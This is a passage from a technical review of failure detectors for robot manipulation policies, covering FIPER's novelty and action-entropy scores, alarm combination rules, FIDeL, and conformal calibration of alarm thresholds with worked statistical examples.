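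RND-OE fits this explanation. On its own, it had its highest timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) with a window of one step and a constant threshold set from the highest score in each calibration rollout. Engineers need to choose the window separately for each score, because the best length was 2 steps for RND-A (the version of RND that scores actions), 15 for logpZO and STAC, 40 for PCA-kmeans and 45 for the entropy score that FIPER uses for actions.

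FIPER did best with windows of 25 and 50 decision points for its two scores. But no Push-T rollout in these tests had more than 38 decision points, and no PushChair rollout had more than 22. The 50-point window therefore summed everything since the start of the rollout on both tasks, and the 25-point window did the same on PushChair. FIPER's thresholds change from step to step, which corrects for the growth of this sum as long as there are successful rollouts of the same age to compare with.

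Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's windows and threshold type based on results from the test rollouts. When Li and colleagues instead chose them using half of those rollouts and tested on the other half, FIPER's TWA fell by 0.040 on average.

The best window also depends on how harmful a late alarm is and how much work a false one creates. Römer and colleagues suggest that a surgical assistant needs early warnings even if more of them are false. In a warehouse, where a misplaced object is rarely dangerous and a person has to check every alarm, a longer window may be better.

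### Action-chunk entropy

FIPER's second score measures how undecided the policy is about what to do next. It needs no additional network. At each decision point, the detector

1. samples B action chunks from the policy for the same observation;
2. takes the B gripper positions predicted for each future step and sorts them into cells of a fixed size;
3. computes the entropy of each step from the share p_c of positions that fall in each cell c, as −Σ p_c log₂ p_c;
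4. adds up the entropies of all H steps in the chunk.

The entropy is 0 if all positions fall in one cell and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in the calibration rollouts.

The variance of the samples is a misleading alternative when a policy has learned several good routes, such as moving the gripper past an obstacle on the left or on the right. The table compares a policy that has two precise routes with one that has no clear plan, using 32 samples and cells 2 cm wide.

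| Sampled sideways positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 at −10 cm and 16 at +10 cm | 100 cm² | 1 bit |
| 32 spread evenly from −8 cm to +8 cm | 21 cm² | 3 bits |

The policy with two precise routes looks almost five times as uncertain when uncertainty is measured by variance. Entropy reverses the order because it doesn't depend on how far apart the occupied cells are.

Römer and colleagues treat the steps of a chunk separately to keep the number of cells manageable. With ten cells along each of three axes, one step needs 1,000 cells. A joint histogram of eight steps would need 10²⁴, far more than any batch of samples could fill. They also use gripper positions instead of joint angles because uncertainty in position is easier to interpret. Adding the gripper's orientation did not improve the results.

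Scoring each step separately also loses information. Suppose half the sampled chunks go left at two successive steps and the other half go right at both. The score is 2 bits, one for each step. If the chunks instead switched sides at random between the two steps, the score would still be 2 bits, even though half of the planned motions would be erratic.

Entropy also rises with the number of good options, however far apart they are. Two equally likely routes give 1 bit per step, and six give 2.6. This is relevant to the Stacking task, where the robot can arrange three blocks in six ways. If the demonstrations vary a lot, successful rollouts will have high entropy too. Römer and colleagues note that this can raise the calibrated threshold and cause the alarm to miss failures. Like STAC, the entropy score stays low when a policy is consistently wrong.

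On the three simulated tasks, Sorting, Stacking and Push-T, the entropy score detected 76% to 99% of failures, compared with 9% to 49% for STAC. The entropy score also raised far more false alarms. On Push-T it flagged 57% of successful rollouts, compared with 7% for STAC, so both had a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Römer and colleagues used a more sensitive type of threshold for entropy than for STAC, which accounts for some of this difference.

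Sampling also adds computation. FIPER drew 32 chunks per decision on Sorting and Stacking, 30 on a physical rope-folding task and 256 on the other two tasks. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for flow-matching policies that needs less computation. It tracks how much the path from noise to action bends during the single pass the policy makes anyway. The path also bends where several actions are valid, for example when the gripper could close on a mug at any of several moments, so this measure has some of the same difficulty as variance.

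### Requiring both signals, or either one

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its sums exceed their thresholds at the same step:

η_O,t > γ_O,t and η_A,t > γ_A,t,

where O stands for observations and A for actions. The reasoning behind this AND rule is that each signal has its own harmless causes. A new tablecloth makes an observation novel, and a choice between two good grasps makes the actions uncertain, but the two should rarely coincide unless the policy is in difficulty. An OR rule would raise the alarm as soon as either sum exceeded its threshold.

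The two rules have different false-alarm bounds. Consider a new successful rollout. Let E_O be the event that the observation score exceeds its threshold at any step, and E_A the same for the action score. Suppose the engineer has calibrated each threshold over whole rollouts, so that P(E_O) ≤ α and P(E_A) ≤ α. An AND alarm can occur only in a rollout where both events occur, so

P(AND alarm) ≤ P(E_O and E_A) ≤ α.

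For the OR rule,

P(OR alarm) = P(E_O) + P(E_A) − P(E_O and E_A) ≤ 2α.

Neither bound requires the scores to be independent. With α = 0.05, each score may flag 5 of 100 successful rollouts on average. If both scores flag the same 5, the AND and OR rules each raise 5 false alarms. If the scores flag 5 each with no overlap, the AND rule raises none and the OR rule raises 10. Giving each score a limit of α/2 keeps the OR rule within α, but it raises both thresholds and makes each score less sensitive.

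The AND bound holds even if only one of the two thresholds is calibrated, because the alarm can't fire more often than either score does alone. But an AND alarm can miss more failures than an OR alarm. If each score misses 10% of failures, an OR alarm misses at most 10%, while an AND alarm misses between 10% and 20%, or more if the scores exceed their thresholds at different times. Suppose a nut slips and the images look novel for three steps, but the policy becomes undecided only afterwards. Without a window, the AND alarm wouldn't fire. A window keeps the earlier novelty in the sum long enough for the two signals to overlap.

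Römer and colleagues compared the rules using the same step-by-step threshold for both.

| Rule | Detection rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| OR | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The OR alarm flagged 95% of successful rollouts, which makes it almost useless at this setting. Even the AND alarm flagged 35%, although the permitted rate α was at most 10%. These rates are consistent with the bounds, because the bounds don't cover step-by-step thresholds or the novel conditions in Römer and colleagues' tests.

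An OR rule works better when both detectors rarely raise false alarms and tend to miss different failures. Agia and colleagues stop the robot if either STAC or a vision-language model gives a warning. In simulated tests where most failures involved stalling or drifting, STAC alone detected 44% of the failures. The combination detected 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On the physical PushChair task, with ten successes and ten failures, STAC caught eight failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten and raised one false alarm. Agia and colleagues caution that combining detectors this way could increase false alarms more in other settings.

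*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also applies an OR rule, to two scores trained on labelled successes and failures. One rates the current image, and the other rates a prediction of the scene after the robot's next actions. With OpenVLA, the policy that outputs actions as tokens, the combined alarm had a TWA of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the current image alone and 0.68 for the prediction alone. With the flow-matching policy π0, the figures were 0.78, 0.75 and 0.76. The gains are small but appear with both policies. The OR rule suits scores trained on failures as well as successes, because they should be less likely to respond to harmless novelty.

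### FIPER's main experiment

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on the three simulated tasks and on two physical ones, Pretzel (the rope-folding task) and PushChair. They used 50 or 10 successful rollouts per task for training and calibration, and separate test rollouts: 400 for Sorting, 800 for Stacking, 300 for Push-T and 20 for each physical task. To provoke failures, they included blocks of new sizes, moved targets, T-shapes with new proportions, and ropes and chairs in new starting positions in the tests.

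The table shows averages over the five tasks, over five random seeds and over values of α from 0.01 to 0.10. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum rollout length.

| Detector | TWA | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | Detection rate | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| logpZO | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| RND-A | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
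| STAC | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| RND-OE alone | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Entropy alone | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| FIPER | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

FIPER had the best TWA and accuracy. It also detected failures earlier than every baseline except PCA-kmeans, whose early alarms mean little because it flagged 76% of successful rollouts. RND-OE and entropy were each faster alone, because an AND alarm fires only once both signals have crossed their thresholds.

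RND-OE is fast partly because it reacts to how the scene looks at the start. On Push-T, its average detection time for the failures it caught was 0.02, which is within the first decision or two of a rollout that can last 38 decisions. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the main thing that can look unusual is the T-shape. RND-OE also flagged 69% of the successful Push-T rollouts.

FIPER was less consistent across tasks than the averages suggest. It had the highest TWA only on PushChair, at 0.83. RND-A had a higher TWA than FIPER on Sorting (0.55 to 0.54), as did PCA-kmeans on Stacking (0.66 to 0.62) and STAC on Push-T (0.58 to 0.55). On Pretzel, entropy alone had a TWA of 0.75 and FIPER 0.68, although FIPER was slightly more accurate.

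Each task also has equal weight in the average, so the 20 PushChair rollouts count as much as the 800 from Stacking. On the three simulated tasks, which provided 1,500 of the 1,540 test rollouts, FIPER and entropy alone have the same average TWA (0.57) and accuracy (0.70). Their detection rates and true-negative rates never differ by more than 0.03. The novelty condition seems to have cancelled almost none of the entropy alarms on these tasks, probably because the observation sum exceeded its threshold in most rollouts.

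Most of the benefit of adding RND came from PushChair, where the true-negative rate rose from 0.60 with entropy alone to 0.93 with FIPER. That task had about 13 successful test rollouts, so FIPER raised roughly four fewer false alarms. On Pretzel the rate rose from 0.64 to 0.70, a difference of less than one rollout out of ten. The AND rule may well be useful, but this experiment supports the entropy score much more strongly than it supports combining entropy with RND.

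Römer and colleagues also applied their own test for scores, checking whether failures in familiar conditions score higher than successes in novel ones. RND-OE and entropy both passed on average, and RND-OE separated these two groups more clearly than PCA-kmeans and logpZO did. But averages don't show the single high-scoring steps that set off an alarm. PCA-kmeans had a larger average gap than RND-OE between failures and successes overall, yet it flagged most successes.

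When Liu and colleagues tested FIPER on two general-purpose policies, it had a lower TWA than RND alone, scoring 0.56 against 0.58 with OpenVLA and 0.68 against 0.75 with π0. With OpenVLA, FIPER was more accurate than RND (0.81 against 0.72), but its alarms came later. Römer and colleagues had designed FIPER for single-task policies and left larger policies to future work. They also acknowledge that 78% accuracy may be too low for a setting such as an assembly line, where missed failures and false alarms are both expensive.

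### Filtering out harmless anomalies

Entropy is an indirect way to tell harmless novelty from real trouble. FIDeL, a detector from Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, puts the question to a vision-language model. It works in three stages:

1. A pretrained image network, separate from the policy, divides each camera image into patches and describes each patch with a vector. FIDeL stores the average and spread of these vectors for every moment of the demonstrations. For a new image, it finds the cheapest way to match the current patches to the stored ones, a calculation known as optimal transport. The score is the lowest matching cost over all stored moments.
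2. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for each patch at each moment of the task. FIDeL flags the image if a large enough share of its patches exceed their thresholds.
3. Qwen 2.5-7b, a vision-language model, receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration and a heatmap of the suspicious areas. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

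FIDeL compares each image with the most similar moment in the demonstrations, so a robot doesn't look abnormal just because it works slowly. Its separate image network may also detect objects that the policy's encoder ignores.

FIDeL's filter is a sequential AND rule. An alarm requires both a high score and an output from the vision-language model that supports the alarm. The filter can remove false alarms but can't add any, and it can also remove correct alarms. The model runs only after the score exceeds its threshold, which saves computation unless anomalies are frequent.

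For their tests, Rolland and colleagues built BotFails, a dataset in which people steer a robot arm by remote control through ten tasks, such as making coffee, sorting screws and measuring a voltage. Some recordings contain harmless anomalies, such as a person walking past in the background, and others contain failures, such as a spilled cup. In a second test, a learned policy controlled the robot during a soldering task.

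Before any threshold or filter was applied, FIDeL's score had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 for detecting anomalous images on BotFails, compared with 0.65 for logpZO. On the soldering task, its ROC-AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for logpZO and 0.54 for STAC. With all three stages, FIDeL's accuracy at detecting failures on BotFails was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

On the soldering task, the true-negative rate of FIDeL's first two stages alone dropped by 23 percentage points when Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal. With the filter, FIDeL had a detection rate of 85.8% and a true-negative rate of 74.8%, but the filter also dismissed a few real failures as harmless.

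These rates are for single images, so they aren't comparable with FIPER's rates for whole rollouts. A true-negative rate of 74.8% means that FIDeL wrongly flags about a quarter of the images that show no failure. Since one alarm stops the robot, FIDeL could interrupt a much larger share of successful rollouts. Rolland and colleagues also note that running the vision-language model takes a lot of computation and that frequent false alarms would slow the detector down. FIDeL may also miss errors that depend on earlier events, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong order, because each image can match a normal moment of the task.

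## Setting one alarm threshold by conformal prediction

Every detector needs a threshold score above which the robot stops. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using only successful rollouts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) introduces the method with a classifier that outputs a set of labels, which must include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For an alarm, the set is a range of normal scores, and the threshold is the top of that range. The simplest version uses the same threshold at every step.

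### The procedure

The engineer first fixes everything that affects the score, including the trained RND networks and the window length, and then

1. runs the policy without the alarm until it has completed N successful rollouts;
2. records the highest score in each one, M_i = max over t of η_t;
3. sorts the N maxima from lowest to highest;
4. computes the rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up;
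5. uses the k-th lowest maximum as the threshold γ.

Suppose nine successful rollouts have maxima of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4. For α = 0.2, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the threshold is 2.6. For α = 0.1, the rank is 9 and the threshold is 3.4. For α = 0.05, the rank is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine maxima, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm never fires.

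The calibration rollouts should come from the policy itself, even though human demonstrations are already available. Huang and colleagues compared the two on their surgical tasks and found that the median of the maxima was 2.2% to 8.4% lower for successful policy rollouts than for held-out demonstrations, and that the maxima usually varied less. A threshold based on demonstrations would therefore probably have been too high, and the alarm would have missed more failures.

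### Why the bound holds

Let M be the highest score of a new rollout that would succeed if left alone. We assume that this rollout is exchangeable with the N calibration rollouts, meaning that all N + 1 could be reordered without changing their joint probability, and that no two rollouts have the same highest score. M is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1 among the highest scores of all the rollouts.

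A false alarm requires M to exceed the k-th lowest calibration maximum, so M must have one of the ranks from k + 1 to N + 1. There are N + 1 − k such ranks, each with probability 1/(N + 1). Therefore

P(false alarm) = (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (N + 1)(1 − α). In the example with nine rollouts and α = 0.1, the new rollout triggers a false alarm only if it has the highest maximum of all ten, which has a probability of 1 in 10. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. Without ties, rounding up lowers the probability by less than 1/(N + 1), so the bound is close to exact when N is large.

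The formula uses N + 1 because the new rollout is ranked with the N calibration rollouts. If the engineer took the ordinary 90th percentile of ten maxima, the threshold could be the ninth lowest. Two of the new rollout's eleven possible ranks would then trigger an alarm, so the false-alarm probability would be 18% rather than the intended 10%.

The bound covers the whole rollout because some score exceeds γ if and only if the highest score does. A rollout with 50 decision points contributes one number to the ranking, its highest score. Only the rollouts need to be exchangeable, not the steps within them, so the scores within a rollout can be correlated in any way. Rollouts can also have different lengths.

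Römer and colleagues describe this method as simple but conservative. A single threshold must be high enough for the moment when normal scores peak, so it may be too high to detect trouble when normal scores are lower. Thresholds that change during the rollout address this. Lee and Har still chose a constant threshold because a new scene can make the robot work faster or slower, so the same step in two rollouts may belong to different parts of the task.

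### The smallest usable calibration set

The threshold is finite only if k ≤ N, which requires

N ≥ 1/α − 1.

A false-alarm bound of 10% requires at least 9 successful rollouts, 5% requires 19, and 1% requires 99. Huang and colleagues used 19 per task, the minimum for α = 0.05, so each threshold was the largest of the 19 maxima.

FIPER averages its results over ten values of α, from 10% down to 1%, but its two physical tasks had only ten successful rollouts each. With ten rollouts, the smallest bound that conformal prediction can certify is 1/11, or 9.1%, so only the 10% setting is large enough. At 9%, the rank is 11 × 0.91 = 10.01, which rounds up to 11, one more than the number of rollouts. The simulated tasks had 50 rollouts each, enough for every setting except 1%.

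The rank formula, applied strictly, would have made nine of the ten thresholds on each physical task infinite, disabling the alarm at those settings. But RND-OE with a constant threshold detected 98% of failures on PushChair on average over the ten settings, so the thresholds must have been finite. The paper gives the corrected rank in its appendix but the ordinary quantile in its main text, which may explain this. Any threshold no higher than the largest of ten maxima has an average false-alarm rate of at least 9.1%, even if the chosen α was 1%. The published results can still be used to compare detectors, but nine of the ten settings on these tasks have no valid bound at the stated rate.

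### The bound is an average over calibration sets

The probability in the rank argument covers both the random choice of calibration rollouts and the random new rollout that follows. Once the robot is in use, the calibration set is fixed, so the threshold has a single false-alarm rate, which is the share of all future successful rollouts that it would flag. This rate may be higher or lower than α.

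With N = 19 and the largest maximum as the threshold, the calculation is short. Let q be the score that exactly 10% of successful rollouts exceed at some step. The true false-alarm rate is above 10% if the threshold is below q, and this happens only if all 19 calibration maxima are below q. If the rollouts are independent, the probability is

0.9^19 = 0.135.

About one calibration set in seven gives an alarm that interrupts more than 10% of successful rollouts, although the stated bound is 5%. The true rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95^19, or 38%, and exceeds 20% with probability 0.8^19, or 1.4%. More than half of calibration sets give a rate below 5%, which offsets the few much higher rates and keeps the average within the bound.

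For any N and k, the true false-alarm rate r follows a Beta distribution:

r ~ Beta(N + 1 − k, k).

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the equivalent result for 1 − r by replacing each score with the share of the population that scores lower. If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1, and the k-th lowest of N such shares follows a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution. With N = k = 19, r has density 19(1 − r)^18 and mean 1/20, which matches the 5% from the rank argument.

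When (N + 1)α is a whole number, the variance of r is α(1 − α)/(N + 2), according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Quadrupling the calibration set therefore roughly halves the standard deviation of r. The table shows this effect for α = 5%, where the average false-alarm rate is exactly 5% in every row.

| Calibration rollouts N | Rank k | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
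|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 39 | 38 | 3.4 points | 8.8% |
| 99 | 95 | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 199 | 190 | 1.5 points | 0.4% |

The risk is similar with a looser target. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, give an example with 30 calibration scores and α = 10%. The true error rate exceeds 15% with probability about 0.15, and exceeds 20% with probability about 0.04.

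An engineer can use the same distribution to find how many rollouts are needed for 90% confidence that one particular threshold meets its target. If the threshold is the largest maximum, the number of rollouts N must be large enough that (1 − α)^N is at most 0.1.

| Permitted false-alarm rate α | Rollouts for the average bound | Rollouts for 90% confidence in one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 |
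| 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example of this variation in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their detector, VLA-TUG, is a small recurrent network that reads the hidden states of a VLA. They trained and calibrated it in 14 runs, each with a different split of the data. With α = 10% and the maximum-score threshold, the false-alarm rate on new rollouts of familiar tasks averaged 9.3%, but it was at or below 10% in only 57% of the runs.

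Podolinsky and colleagues argue that a method that always returns a threshold can give a false sense of safety. The result doesn't contradict the conformal bound, because the bound only limits the average false-alarm rate. Chance alone would also produce about this much variation. The calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successes. With 78 successes for calibration and 78 for testing, the measured rate should have a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points, and the reported one was 4.4. A false-alarm rate measured in one small test is therefore weak evidence about whether the calibration worked.

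### Training the score on the calibration rollouts

The rank argument also requires the score to treat calibration and new rollouts alike. Training RND on the calibration rollouts violates this requirement, because the predictor then fits them more closely than new ones. The calibration maxima and the threshold are then too low, which causes too many false alarms.

Suppose the RND predictor is trained on ten successful rollouts, and the same ten are then used for calibration. Their highest errors range from 0.2 to 0.4, so the threshold is set at 0.4. Ten new successful rollouts under the same conditions have highest errors from 0.3 to 0.8, because the predictor was not trained on their images. The alarm could flag most of them, even though the calculation gave a false-alarm rate of about 9%. In the worst case, the predictor memorises the calibration rollouts, the threshold is close to zero,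 and the alarm flags every new success.

FIPER reused its rollouts in this way, which Römer and colleagues defend by saying that it worked well in practice. On the physical tasks, splitting the ten rollouts evenly would have left five for calibration, and the smallest bound would have been 1/6, or 17%.

Their results don't show how much harm the reuse did. RND-OE with a constant threshold flagged 55% of successful rollouts on average, far above the permitted rate, but most test rollouts took place under novel conditions, which the bound doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues attribute the high rate to the novel conditions, and suggest that separate training data and a larger calibration set might help.

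STAC has no network to train, so it can't overfit the calibration rollouts. With the same type of threshold, it flagged 17% of successes. RND-A and logpZO were trained on the calibration rollouts but flagged only 20% and 16%, so reusing training rollouts for calibration doesn't always cause a large excess of false alarms. RND-OE may have overfitted more than the others or responded more strongly to the novel conditions. Recalibrating it on fresh rollouts would show which explanation is right.

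Other researchers used separate data for training and calibration. For each group of simulated tasks, Lee and Har trained RND on 50 successful rollouts and calibrated on another 50. On their physical robot, they used 20 for each. Huang and colleagues trained their RND baseline on the demonstrations and used the 19 policy rollouts only for calibration. This second approach is useful when rollouts are scarce, because the demonstrations already exist and every successful rollout can be used to set the threshold.

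The same rule applies to any choice that affects the score. If an engineer tries 50 window lengths and keeps the one that gives the lowest calibration maxima, the threshold will again be too low. The engineer should choose the window using other data.

### The bound says nothing about missed failures

The rank argument uses only successful rollouts, so it does not guarantee that the alarm will detect failures. The calibration maxima show how high scores go when the robot succeeds, but failures may score far above that level or below it. Even an infinite threshold, which would never raise an alarm, satisfies the false-alarm bound.

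Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds for any score, even random noise, but that the usefulness of the result depends on the score. If an alarm's highest score in each rollout were a random number unrelated to the outcome, a 5% threshold would flag about 5% of successes and 5% of failures, so the alarm would be correctly calibrated but useless for detecting failures.

Huang and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They calibrated several scores on the same 19 rollouts per task, with α = 5%, and tested them on 80 successes and 320 failures. The table shows four scores computed from the wrist camera. The world-model score measures how poorly the observed scene fits the model's learned prediction of what follows the robot's actions.

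| Score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| World-model score | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| logpZO | 2.5% | 61.9% |
| RND | 2.5% | 42.2% |
| World model's own uncertainty | 0.0% | 4.1% |

All four had the same guarantee, and none raised more than two false alarms, but their detection rates ranged from 4% to 96%. The rates also varied by type of failure. RND detected all 10 rollouts in which an extra needle appeared in the scene, but none of the 20 in which the gripper drifted sideways while moving a ring toward a post. The engineer would not have learned about either kind of variation from the calibration data.

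RND's detection rate was low partly because of where its thresholds were set. When Huang and colleagues used the test results to choose a threshold for each task, allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, RND's detection rate rose from 42.2% to 57.8%. With only 19 calibration rollouts, one unusually high maximum determines the threshold, which can then miss many failures that a slightly lower threshold would catch.

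### Bounding both errors with labelled failures

Labelled failures make it possible to bound the detection rate as well. Podolinsky and colleagues do this with Learn-then-Test, a method that treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. They target a false-alarm rate of at most α and an early-detection rate of at least b. An early detection is an alarm at or before the moment the failure becomes apparent. Gemini, an AI model, labelled these moments from video for about one cent per failed rollout.

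For each of 181 candidate thresholds, the method counts the calibration successes that the alarm would flag and the calibration failures that it would not detect early. For each count, it uses the binomial distribution to compute the probability of a count that low if the threshold missed the corresponding target. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the method tests them in a fixed order from 40 starting points and passes a threshold only if the larger of its two probabilities is at most 0.1/40 = 0.0025. Among the thresholds that pass, it selects the one with the most early detections. If none passes, it returns no threshold.

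With a probability of at least 90% over calibration sets, every threshold that passes meets both targets, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average. The requirements for passing are also much stricter. With 80 calibration successes and a false-alarm target of 10%, conformal prediction would choose the 73rd lowest maximum, so 7 of the 80 successes would exceed the threshold. Learn-then-Test would allow only one to exceed it, because even a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would flag two or fewer of 80 successes with a probability of about 0.01, which is above the 0.0025 limit.

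This helps explain why Podolinsky and colleagues could not certify low false-alarm rates. They tested the method on the same 14 runs, with 92 to 120 failures in each calibration set. At a false-alarm target of 10%, it could not certify even a 10% early-detection rate in half of the runs. For four looser settings, the table gives the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs. The measured rates come from new rollouts of familiar tasks and are averaged over the certified runs.

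| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured early-detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 39.2% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 84.5% |

Every certified run met both targets on familiar tasks. On tasks absent from calibration, where exchangeability fails, 40% to 86% of certified runs met the false-alarm target.

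The perfect record on familiar tasks is partly due to cautious thresholds. With a false-alarm target of 15%, the certified thresholds had a rate of only 5.3%. The ordinary conformal threshold had a rate of 14.2% and detected 64.8% of failures early, compared with 39.2% for Learn-then-Test. An engineer who can accept a bound on the average false-alarm rate would therefore detect many more failures early with the conformal threshold, but with no guarantee about those detections.

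The first row also shows that a certificate can be valid but nearly useless. An alarm that flagged a random 15% of all rollouts at the first step would meet both of its targets.

Certification is even harder on physical robots, where Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run, too few for Learn-then-Test to certify any useful pair of targets. The detection guarantee also covers only failures from the same distribution as the labelled failures. If nearly all the calibration failures were missed grasps, the guarantee wouldn't show how often the alarm detects a spilled cup.

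### How many alarms are correct

Even if both error rates are known, they don't directly give the probability that an alarm is correct. That also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose it fails in 2% of rollouts, and the alarm detects 90% of failures and flags 5% of successes. In 1,000 rollouts,

- 20 fail, and the alarm detects 18 of them;
- 980 succeed, and the alarm flags 49 of them.

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct, so a person who responds to every alarm would usually find nothing wrong. If an unlucky calibration set raises the true false-alarm rate to 10%, there are 98 false alarms and only 16% of alarms are correct.

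In general, if p is the share of rollouts that fail, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate).

Podolinsky and colleagues put their two certified targets into this formula to get a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct. Their bounds were between 58% and 71%, but failures made up more than half of their data. With a 20% false-alarm target and a 35% early-detection target, the bound was 70.7%. For a policy that fails in 2% of rollouts, the same targets would give a bound of only 3.4%.

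One way to choose the false-alarm rate α is to decide what share of alarms should be correct. If a policy fails in 2% of rollouts and the alarm detects 90% of those failures, α must be about 1.8% for half of all alarms to be correct. Conformal prediction needs at least 54 successful rollouts to guarantee that rate. For 90% of alarms to be correct, α must be about 0.2%, which takes 489 rollouts. The higher threshold would probably miss more failures, so α would have to be even lower. α must also fall as the policy improves. If the failure rate drops from 2% to 1% while α stays at 5% and detection at 90%, the share of correct alarms drops from 27% to 15%.

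## Thresholds that change during a rollout

A constant threshold has to be above the scores that successful rollouts reach in their noisiest phase, so it may be too high to catch problems in quieter phases. On Square, for example, the score might average 1 while the arm carries the nut through free space and 3 while it fits the nut over the peg. If the threshold is 3.9, the score can rise to 3.5 in free space, more than three times its normal level, without an alarm. Römer and colleagues found that their scores varied considerably within a rollout and were often lowest at the start. Adding up scores over a window makes the early values even lower relative to later ones, because the first few sums have fewer terms.

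A threshold that follows the normal course of the score can be strict in quiet phases and lenient in noisy ones. A conformal band lets the threshold vary this way while keeping the bound on false alarms over the whole rollout. It fixes the threshold's shape first, then calibrates a single number that scales it.

### Building the band

Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed the method for curves of any kind, such as the growth rates of children. For an alarm, each curve is the score of one successful rollout over time. The engineer

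1. splits the successful rollouts at random into m "shape" rollouts and l "width" rollouts;
2. uses the shape rollouts to compute the mean score μ(t) at each step and a modulation function s(t), which is positive and sets how the width of the band varies over time;
3. finds the largest scaled deviation of each width rollout, R_i = max over t of (η_i(t) − μ(t))/s(t);
4. takes k as the ⌈(l + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest of these l values;
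5. sets the threshold γ_t = μ(t) + k·s(t).

Suppose a rollout has three steps, and the shape rollouts give μ = (1, 2, 3) and s = (0.5, 1, 0.5). The table shows the calculation for one width rollout.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean μ(t) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Modulation s(t) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score of the width rollout | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Scaled deviation | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Threshold for k = 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

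This rollout contributes its largest scaled deviation, 1.5. With nine width rollouts and an α of 10%, k is the largest of the nine values, here 1.8. A score of 3.5 then triggers an alarm at the first step but not at the second or third.

A new rollout crosses the threshold at some step if and only if its largest scaled deviation exceeds k. Each rollout again contributes one number, so the rank argument for a constant threshold, which is the special case μ(t) = 0 and s(t) = 1, applies unchanged. The earlier results on sample size and on variation between calibration sets therefore also hold for bands, with l in place of N.

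The shape must not depend on the width rollouts. Suppose an engineer set s(t) to the largest deviation among the width rollouts at each step. No width rollout could then have a scaled deviation above 1, so k could not exceed 1. A new rollout would cross the threshold whenever it scored higher than every width rollout at any single step, which could happen often in a long rollout.

Diquigiovanni and colleagues use the absolute difference |η_i(t) − μ(t)| in step 3 because they want a band with upper and lower edges. Römer and colleagues also use the absolute difference but keep only the upper edge. Their bound on the false-alarm rate still holds, but rollouts with unusually low scores can also raise k, which makes the alarm less sensitive than necessary. If low and high extremes were equally common and rarely occurred in the same rollout, the false-alarm rate would be about half of α. The loss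 of sensitivity is probably smaller for novelty scores, because they cannot fall below zero but can spike far above their mean.

The appendix to Xu and colleagues' paper reverses the difference, giving μ(t) minus the score, which measures how far scores fall below the mean. If s(t) = 1 and normal scores fell at most 1 below the mean but spiked up to 5 above it, k would be at most 1, and ordinary spikes would set off the alarm. The sign is probably a misprint, because the paper describes an upper threshold that covers successful rollouts. A reimplementation should subtract the mean from the score.

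### Constant and data-driven modulation

The bound holds for any modulation function s(t) that the engineer chooses without using the width rollouts, so the choice affects only the alarm's sensitivity. Multiplying s(t) by a constant does not change the threshold, because k falls in proportion. A constant s(t) keeps the threshold at a fixed distance from the mean curve, which helps when the average score changes during the task but not when only the spread of scores changes.

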